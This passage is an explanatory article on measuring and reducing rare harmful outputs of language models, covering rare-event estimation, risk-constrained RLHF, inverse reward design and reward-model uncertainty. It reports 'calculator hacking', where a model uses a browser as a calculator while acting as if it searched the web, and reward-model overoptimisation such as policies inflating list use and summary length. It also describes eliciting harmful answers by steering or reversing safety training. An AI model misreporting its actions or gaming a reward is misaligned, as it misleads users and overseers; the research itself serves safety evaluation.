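Fitting minimises the loss, which grows when the model is confidently wrong. If the model scores a harmful answer 5 points above the harmless one, the loss on that pair is about 5, compared with 0.69 if it scores them equally. But ten of these pairs add only 0.001 to the average. A large network may still learn the harm from ten examples, especially if the language model it started from already associates the drugs with danger, but the average doesn't show whether it did. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about language models in general, that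 training to minimise average loss can leave very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

They add that a rare failure can become common when the inputs change. Optimisation can have the same effect. If users like the dangerous advice, training on the learned reward might raise its rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A million answers would then contain 10,000 harmful ones instead of 100, but the reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons would stay the same.

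### The rule of three

Testing the finished policy can miss rare failures, even over many trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, which they call the rule of three. After 30,000 such trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level.

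In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information about the secret through its running time. Two thousand attempts typically produced no unsafe code from either the original model or the trained one. The rule of three allows a failure rate as high as 1 in 667 for both, so these results could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

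The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that the tests resemble later use. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 100 answers to each of 300 prompts. Because the trials cover so few prompts, as many as 1% of all prompts could trigger the failure every time.

A change in the policy or its users breaks the assumption altogether. A single update, or a popular new way of using the system, changes the odds of failure in many conversations at once. Failures then come in clusters, and the old tests no longer sample the answers people get.

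Even rewording a request can greatly change how often a model responds harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a chatbot reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would respond harmfully to the original wording about once in 8 million attempts, and to the worst of the 25 rewordings 28% of the time.

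### Expected cost and tail risk

A failure rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. One way to include severity is to give each answer a cost. Expected cost is the average over all answers. Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the cost that 99% of answers do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average cost of the worst 1%. The table applies these measures to two policies that each give 1,000 answers:

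| Policy | Answers costing 0 | Answers costing 10 | Answers costing 1,000 | Expected cost | VaR at 99% | CVaR at 99% | CVaR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small errors | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One severe error | 999 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The policies have the same expected cost. The policy with the severe error has the lower VaR at 99%, because an error in 1 of 1,000 answers lies beyond the cut-off. Its CVaR is higher at 99% but not at 90%, because CVaR at 90% averages the severe error with 99 harmless answers. A developer therefore has to choose a level about as extreme as the harm is rare, and estimating CVaR at a more extreme level takes more answers.

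### A separate model for costs

When one reward model scores both helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer can make up for some harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them. People compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model r, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model c, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. Training then solves

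maximise: average r − β × KL divergence

subject to: average c ≤ τ

where τ is the highest average cost that the developer accepts. In practice, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it.

A cost limit needs a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone do not provide. People therefore also label each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss for a pair in which answer A is more harmful than answer B:

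loss = −log σ(c(A) − c(B)) − log σ(s_A c(A)) − log σ(s_B c(B))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The labels also capture harms that comparisons miss, because people can label both answers unsafe when both reveal the same private detail.

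The limit applies only to the average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit τ is −10, 97% of a policy's answers have a cost of −11, and the other 3% are clearly unsafe and have a cost of 20. The average is −10.07, so the policy meets the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained policy meets the limit, but the guarantee still applies only to the average. Because safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average, *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains on CVaR instead. That method fixes the level of caution during training, whereas *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes it adjustable when the model is in use.

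### Constraining the whole cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full range of costs before and after training. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of each policy's answers from lowest to highest. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the new policy's answers do not exceed, and Q₀(q) the same for the starting model. At q = 0.9, for example, this is the cost at the 90% mark. Ideally, the new policy would have a lower or equal cost at every mark, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. RAD approximates this by requiring

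average over q of w(q) × max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) ≥ κ

The weight w(q) sets how much each part of the distribution counts, and κ is the improvement the developer demands. Equal weights give the average cost. CVaR at 90% gives a weight of 10 to the most costly tenth of answers and 0 to the rest. Other choices increase the weight gradually towards the costly end.

The formula in this requirement counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose every answer of the starting model has a cost of 0, and after training 95% have a cost of −11 and 5% have a cost of 20. With equal weights, the formula gives 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which satisfies κ = 10 although the worst answers have become much worse. The new average is −9.45, which would fail Safe RLHF's limit of −10. The policy would also fail with CVaR weights, because the formula then gives only 5.5, but a similar trade-off within the worst tenth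 can still pass. Chittepu and colleagues prove that their requirement guarantees the full improvement only if no weighted part of the distribution gets worse. They report that such deterioration typically approaches zero by the end of training.

The researchers tested seven weightings on a 3-billion-parameter model and trained each version three times. They also trained a Safe RLHF policy with the same reward and cost models. In one test, they used the cost model to estimate how many answers to held-out prompts were safe. In the other, they used GPT-4o-mini to pick the less harmful answer to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests they had not used in training.

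| Weighting | Safe answers, according to the cost model | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| VaR at 90% | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR at 90% | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

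The starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time and Safe RLHF did so 93% of the time, so most of the gain came from having a cost constraint at all. On HarmBench, Safe RLHF beat the starting model in 68.1% of comparisons and lost in 11.5%. RAD's further gains are smaller and less certain. The equal and Wang weightings did not beat Safe RLHF, and CVaR's lead of under 4 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. The power weighting has the clearest lead, with standard deviations of 2.0 points for wins and 2.7 for losses.

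The HarmBench result also depends on a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, and it may miss the same harms as the cost model. It was asked only which answer was less harmful, so a blunt refusal would presumably beat a careful reply. A win rate also doesn't measure tail risk. It counts how often one policy's answer was less harmful, so a policy could win most comparisons and still give the most dangerous answer.

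Changing the weights also doesn't make rare answers appear. A harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers is absent from about 90% of batches of 1,000 answers, and in those batches even CVaR can't penalise it.

### Sampling failures on purpose

Developers can make a known harm more frequent in the training data. If they put it in 1,000 of the 50,000 pairs, a reward model that gets all of those pairs wrong loses 2 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.02. But the dataset then no longer shows how common the harm is in normal use.

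Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from a modified version that gives them more often, then correcting for the difference. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the modified model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely under that model as under the original. The estimated rate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

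Angell and colleagues created the modified model by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activity, to make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They first showed that judging a model by one answer per request is misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

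Reichherzer and colleagues create failures by reversing the effect of safety training. They compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after that training, then push them back past the original model until failures become common, and label about 1,000 of the resulting answers. They use the probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate drops as the push weakens, and from that they estimate the safety-trained model's failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. They also applied importance sampling to the same answers. It was more accurate for short expressions that fail in only one way, but it sometimes missed by a wide margin on longer code, where failures took several forms that the push did not always reproduce. The first method avoided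 these large errors.

Steering and reversed safety training both rely on a modified model and require access to the model's internal workings or exact probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model. It repeatedly moves the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

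Any of these estimates can be too high or too low. In experiments on very small models, with one to four layers, Parulekar and Liu found that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest failures and return an estimate of exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate. A developer who fears a catastrophe may prefer the overestimate, while one with few people to investigate false alarms may not.

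### Forecasts from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast rare behaviours in a much larger deployment. They measure the probability that each prompt elicits the unwanted behaviour. They can do this even if the behaviour never appears in the test. The highest probabilities tend to grow predictably with the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when the number of prompts increases tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻² and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹.

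Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in a test. In their main experiment, prompts asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time.

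The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, and both sets of prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. They also mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring harmful answers in general would have required far more sampling. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any answer that a judge considers harmful. They used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

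Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted again in real conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. For GPT-5.4, however, using the previous model's rates as the forecast worked about as well overall, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

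The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

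### Harms that the cost model does not recognise

A limit on costs can protect only against harms that the cost model scores as high-cost. Suppose the cost model has not learned that two drugs interact, and it assigns a cost of −11 to advice to combine them, the same as for a harmless answer. A policy that gives this advice 1% of the time can then have the same cost distribution as one that never gives it. No choice of weights can distinguish the two policies, because every weighting uses the same costs.

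Focusing on the tail can also weaken protection against a harm that the cost model detects but scores too low. A harm given only a moderate cost may fall outside the worst tenth, and CVaR then gives it no weight. Chittepu and colleagues' CVaR policy had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, though a lower cost in its worst tenth.

Their first test doesn't resolve this objection, because it scored the policies with the same cost model used to train them. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset behind these cost models, also relied on the training cost model to show that Safe RLHF lowered costs. HarmBench is more informative because it uses new prompts and a separate judge. The small gains there suggest that putting more weight on the tail can help with unfamiliar requests. But HarmBench consists of requests for harmful content, which harmlessness labels are meant to cover, so it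 doesn't test ordinary questions whose harmful answers nobody labelled.

Estimates of rare failures have a similar limit because they depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of requests, and finds that comparisons between models change with the definition. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time.

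Williams and colleagues' simulation is a partial exception, because an automated audit also searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But that behaviour was relatively common, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would find rare ones.

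The cost model also learns from a limited set of comparisons and labels. If only ten of its 50,000 training pairs contain a harm, it can miss that harm and lose as little accuracy as an ordinary reward model would. A constraint on the tail can reduce the harm only if the cost model recognises it, so developers first need to add enough examples of the harm to the training data.

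## Situations nobody anticipated

If developers know about a rare harm, such as a dangerous drug combination that appears in ten of 50,000 comparisons, they can write more examples, label them and test the result. They cannot do this for a kind of situation that is missing from the data and that they have not thought of. No benchmark tests for it, and nobody has designed a feature to detect it.

An ordinary reward model still gives a score in a situation nobody anticipated, and the score doesn't show that it is a guess. The Bradley-Terry probability doesn't show this either, because it depends only on the difference between two scores, and a model can score two unfamiliar answers far apart. A better system would report how uncertain each score is, so that training or planning could treat uncertain scores with caution or leave the decision to a person. Both options work only if the reported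 uncertainty is high where the scores are unreliable.

### The lava example

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot comes to lava, Alice would want it to go around. But she never thought of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that maximises this function may drive straight in.

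Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants rather than the definition of it. She chose the function because it produced good behaviour on grass and dirt. A function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on that terrain, so her choice is no evidence against such a penalty. The robot should consider the two functions equally likely.

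Ordinary fitting would choose a single weight for lava, as it did for the cleaning robot's vases, whereas inverse reward design keeps every weight consistent with the evidence.

### The observation model and the posterior

The function Alice wrote is the proxy, with weights w̃, and the function she really wants is the true reward, with weights w*. Both are weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment:

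P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(α × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

This formula is the observation model, where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α describes how good the designer is at choosing proxies. When α is 0, she picks one at random, and when it is very high, she almost always picks the best.

Bayes' rule reverses it to give the posterior, which is the probability that a candidate w is the true reward, given the proxy:

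P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(α w·φ̃) / Z(w)

φ̃ is the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and P(w) is the prior, the candidate's probability before anyone sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gives a high reward to all behaviour would seem likely, even though it doesn't explain why Alice preferred this proxy to others.

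Suppose the robot can reach the target in training by crossing six squares of dirt, or two of dirt and two of grass. Alice's proxy gives −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. Assume that her only other option was a proxy that sends the robot over the grass, that α is 1, and that the four candidates below start with equal probability:

| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance that Alice writes this proxy | Posterior |
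|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 33.1% |
| −1, −3, −10 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 33.1% |
| −1, −3, +10 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 33.1% |
| −1, 0, 0 | −6 | −2 | 2% | 0.7% |

Alice's proxy almost rules out the candidate that tolerates grass. The other three remain equally likely because they differ only in how they treat lava, and the training map had none.

Z(w) is very hard to calculate for a realistic number of proxies, because each proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other computes how the robot would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if she had demonstrated that behaviour α times.

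### Worst-case planning

On a new map, the robot can take a direct route across three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour across seven squares of dirt:

| Route | If lava is worth 0 | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3 | −13 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, because the possible penalty and the possible bonus cancel out. Averaging over the posterior over reward functions is the same as planning with a single average reward function, so the uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour around the lava.

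Their algorithm samples sets of weights from the posterior and uses the lowest reward that any of them gives. It worked much better when it took the lowest reward separately at each step than when it took the lowest total over a whole route. With the whole-route total, a single set of weights had to give low rewards to every kind of terrain at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for measuring rewards. Adding a constant to the features doesn't change which route has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the highest worst-case reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features in training. They think this worked because their test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

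### Tests with and without a lava feature

The experiments used small grids. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including one for lava that was always zero in training. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the proxy reward literally could mistake lava for the target. With inverse reward design, the robot entered lava less often in both versions, and in the second it headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target.

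A harder version had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The proxy was a linear reward function learned from 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares, none of them lava. Inverse reward design worked about as well as it had with a lava feature. The lava readings differed from the training readings in ways that Alice's proxy could not reliably evaluate, so some of the likely reward functions gave lava a very low score.

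Results were much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as grass, dirt or target and then based the reward on those labels. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it as a target. Robots then entered lava more often, whether or not they used inverse reward design. A system that assigns everything to a familiar category can discard the evidence that something is new before the reward function receives it.

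The method also depends on its prior. If the prior contains no reward function close to the true one, the method can't find one, however much evidence it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives only the red, green and blue values of each square. A weighted sum of those three values probably can't express what people want from different terrains, so the prior would contain no good candidate.

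Another limit is that worst-case planning avoids beneficial surprises as well as harmful ones. In the paper's example, the robot would also stay away from a giant pot of gold. With a less pessimistic algorithm, the robot would collect more gold but also enter more lava.

### Further questions to the designer

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, collect more evidence about a single true reward by asking the designer to write a separate reward function for each of several environments. In studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time on average than finding one function for all the environments. In new environments, the regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) was 69.8% lower. Participants in the grid study tried to reproduce a path they had been shown, so they didn't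 have to work out their own preferences.

Ratner and colleagues plan with the average of the posterior, which ignores the remaining uncertainty. The designer also has to think of a kind of environment before she can write a reward for it.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let an algorithm choose the questions. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the right flight, which costs $7. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight during training, so she never adds a penalty for overnight flights, and it later buys one she doesn't want.

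Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best of those on offer. The active version also has Alice compare worse options. She is given two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the algorithm infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

The algorithm picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

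expected gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known

The second term excludes questions whose answers are unpredictable only because people answer them inconsistently. In the lava example, suppose Alice answers without error. Another question about dirt and grass would provide only about 0.06 bits of information, because the posterior already predicts her answer with 99.3% confidence. Asking whether she would take the direct route or the detour on the new map would provide about 0.92 bits.

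Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers who answered 20 questions about flights or about a grid with hot and cold objects. After as few as five questions, small sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the options were random. Choosing informative questions helped further and often recovered the true reward function. But real people may answer less accurately than the simulations assumed, especially when the options are hard to compare.

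The questions refer to the training environment, which contained overnight flights but would not contain lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from training. They suggest designing new environments as well as new questions, but this would help only if the algorithm could generate the missing feature.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

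A reward model for language has too many weights for researchers to compare every possible reward function. They often approximate the range by training several reward models on the same judgments, each from a different random starting point. This group is called an ensemble. Its members should agree where the data determine the score and may disagree elsewhere.

Suppose five reward models give a familiar answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. They give a strange answer 5, 0, 4, −1 and 4.5. The choice between the two answers depends on how the developer combines the scores:

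| Rule | Familiar answer | Strange answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Median | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.01 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.00 | −0.60 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | −1 |

The mean and median give the strange answer the higher score. The other rules score the familiar answer higher because they are pessimistic, meaning they lower a score when the models disagree. Averaging alone was enough in the two-room grid, where the models rarely overrated the same square.

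Whether an ensemble disagrees about an untested harm can depend on a detail as small as the weight penalty used in training. With the cleaning robot, the usual penalty on large weights would give a broken vase a weight of 0 in all five models, so they would agree. If the penalty instead keeps each weight near its random starting value, the models might have vase weights of 0.8, −1.1, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.4. The mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 0.67, so a pessimistic score falls by 0.67 for each broken vase even though nobody labelled one. The score would fall just as much for each repaired vase if the models had the same weights for repairs.

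Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of a model's scores, so one model might also score every answer 3 points lower than the others do, and its score would always be the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by adding a small penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each training pair near zero.

### Ensemble tests in 2023

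Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained ensembles of five reward models on comparisons labelled by this larger model, and in some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

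Using the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers improved the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model when labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. The two pessimistic ways of combining the ensemble's scores, taking the lowest score or the mean minus half the variance, showed no overoptimisation, but taking the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

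Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and also varied the language models that the reward models started from. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then turned each language model into five reward models.

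The resulting 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy. On comparisons of summaries, for example, models of the middle size averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models built from the same language model agreed more, including on answers that the others scored much lower.

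An ensemble built from five different language models therefore worked better. When it used the largest reward models and averaged their scores, a still larger reward model scored its best-of-64 summaries above the starting policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble built from one language model and 85.3% for the average single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean usually did as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score did worse overall.

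Even the more varied ensemble failed when all its members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change.

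If all five models give such an answer scores close to 5, the mean minus one standard deviation is also close to 5, and pessimism offers no protection. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between two choices but underestimate it far from the training data. An unanticipated harm is likely to be far from that data. The models may all extrapolate in the same way because they share training data and a network design and have learned from similar text.

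### Uncertainty estimates in 2026

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two are ensembles, and one switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its score changes. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, calculates uncertainty from the features that the training comparisons varied:

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ ddᵀ

Here z is the list of features a language model computes for an answer, and d is the difference between the two answers' features in a training pair. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the uncertainty before training. Suppose λ is 1 and one feature counts broken vases. The uncertainty is 1 per broken vase if no training pair differs in the number of broken vases, and falls to 0.1 per broken vase if 99 pairs each differ by one broken vase and nothing else.

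This calculation gives high uncertainty to untested features even if nobody thought of them. But it can only account for differences that appear in z. If the language model computes the same features for a safe and a dangerous combination of drugs, the calculation gives both the same uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* trained these methods on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. No method was best in every setting. Results depended most on the size of the language model and whether developers had already trained it as a reward model. As models grew, gains on the combined measure of accuracy and confidence shrank, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies, and RewardBench consists of situations that its designers anticipated.

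Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the main ensemble rules relate to one another. They start with a range of possible rewards for an answer and imagine an adversary who can make the low ones more likely, at a cost. The resulting pessimistic score is

−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

where r is each model's score. With a very large β this equals the mean, and with a very small one it equals the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the strange answer in the earlier example, whose scores don't follow a bell curve, the exact formula and this shortcut give:

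| β | Exact pessimistic score | Bell-curve shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.29 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −28.5 |

When β is small, the shortcut is far too pessimistic and gives a score well below the lowest from any model. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is theoretical, and they warn that a pessimistic score is useful only if the uncertainty estimate behind it reflects real gaps in what the reward model has learned.

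Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for unfamiliar answers without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, they assume the answer is unusual and lower its score. Like the energy score, this method flags unfamiliar text, but it uses the reward model's internal features instead of its final scores.

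They tested it by picking the best of up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. The small network had trained only on answers to school maths problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512:

| Score used to pick the answer | School maths | Harder maths | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
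| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. On the two unfamiliar ones, it worked best without the reward model, which meant simply choosing the most typical answer. These tasks have correct answers, and unusual answers are often garbled or mistaken. The results don't show whether the penalty would catch a fluent answer that causes harm.

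Like the KL penalty, this one does little against harmful answers that the policy already gives often. The small network learns from the policy's own answers, which Yu and colleagues use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. Advice that the policy often gives therefore counts as familiar even if no labeler has ever judged it, and the penalty could be smaller for common but dangerous advice than for an unusual warning.

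Yu and colleagues also argue that an earlier method, which kept the selected answers close to the policy's usual ones, was too cautious and rejected better answers that were only slightly unfamiliar. They, too, have to choose how strong to make their penalty. On school maths, the best setting gave most of the weight to the penalty, but the best setting for an unforeseen situation can't be measured in advance.

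### When asking a person helps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions would become an important use of the posterior. In the lava example, suppose the robot can ask what the red squares are worth before it chooses a route. If Alice answers −10, it takes the detour, and otherwise it goes straight. Its average reward is then about −1, compared with −3 for always going straight and −7 for always taking the detour. Asking therefore gains about 2 points over ignoring the uncertainty and about 6 over avoiding everything new.

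This works because Alice knows that lava destroys robots. She forgot to mention it, and a question at the right moment reminds her. Many gaps in learned rewards are probably like this, since people can often recognise a harm they would never have listed.

But suppose the red squares are a new material that Alice has never seen either. If she says so, the robot learns nothing about whether the material is harmful. If she guesses that it is harmless, her answer does damage, because the robot treats it as evidence and dismisses the possible harm that kept it on the detour. An algorithm should give less weight to a person's answers about things they have no experience of, but it first has to find out which things those are.

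More data also can't settle every uncertain case. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, distinguishes ambiguity in human judgments from the reward model's lack of knowledge. Collecting more judgments can reduce the lack of knowledge, but it won't resolve a disagreement among people about whether an answer is harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering an answer's reward to account for both kinds of uncertainty. That makes training more cautious about disputed answers, but someone still has to decide what the system should do with them.

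Human reviewers also have limited time. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers contains an unforeseen harm, and a detector catches 90% of these answers but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million answers, it would flag about 50,000, of which 90 are harmful. A reviewer would find one harmful answer in about 560 flagged, and might soon start approving flagged answers without much thought. Hahami and colleagues mention work that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model instead. This saves human time, but the stronger model could miss the same harms as the reward model.

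Developers normally use the reward model only during training, when they can fairly easily pause and collect labels for uncertain answers. A chatbot in public use usually answers without the reward model, so it has no uncertainty estimate unless developers keep the reward model running or train the chatbot to recognise when to ask. A robot at the edge of a lava field can wait for a reply, but a car on a motorway needs a safe default it can use without one.

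When nobody knows whether something is harmful, a small test may provide evidence. The robot could push a stone onto one red square and see what happens, if its designers have some reason to think the test is safe.

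## Widening what the reward covers

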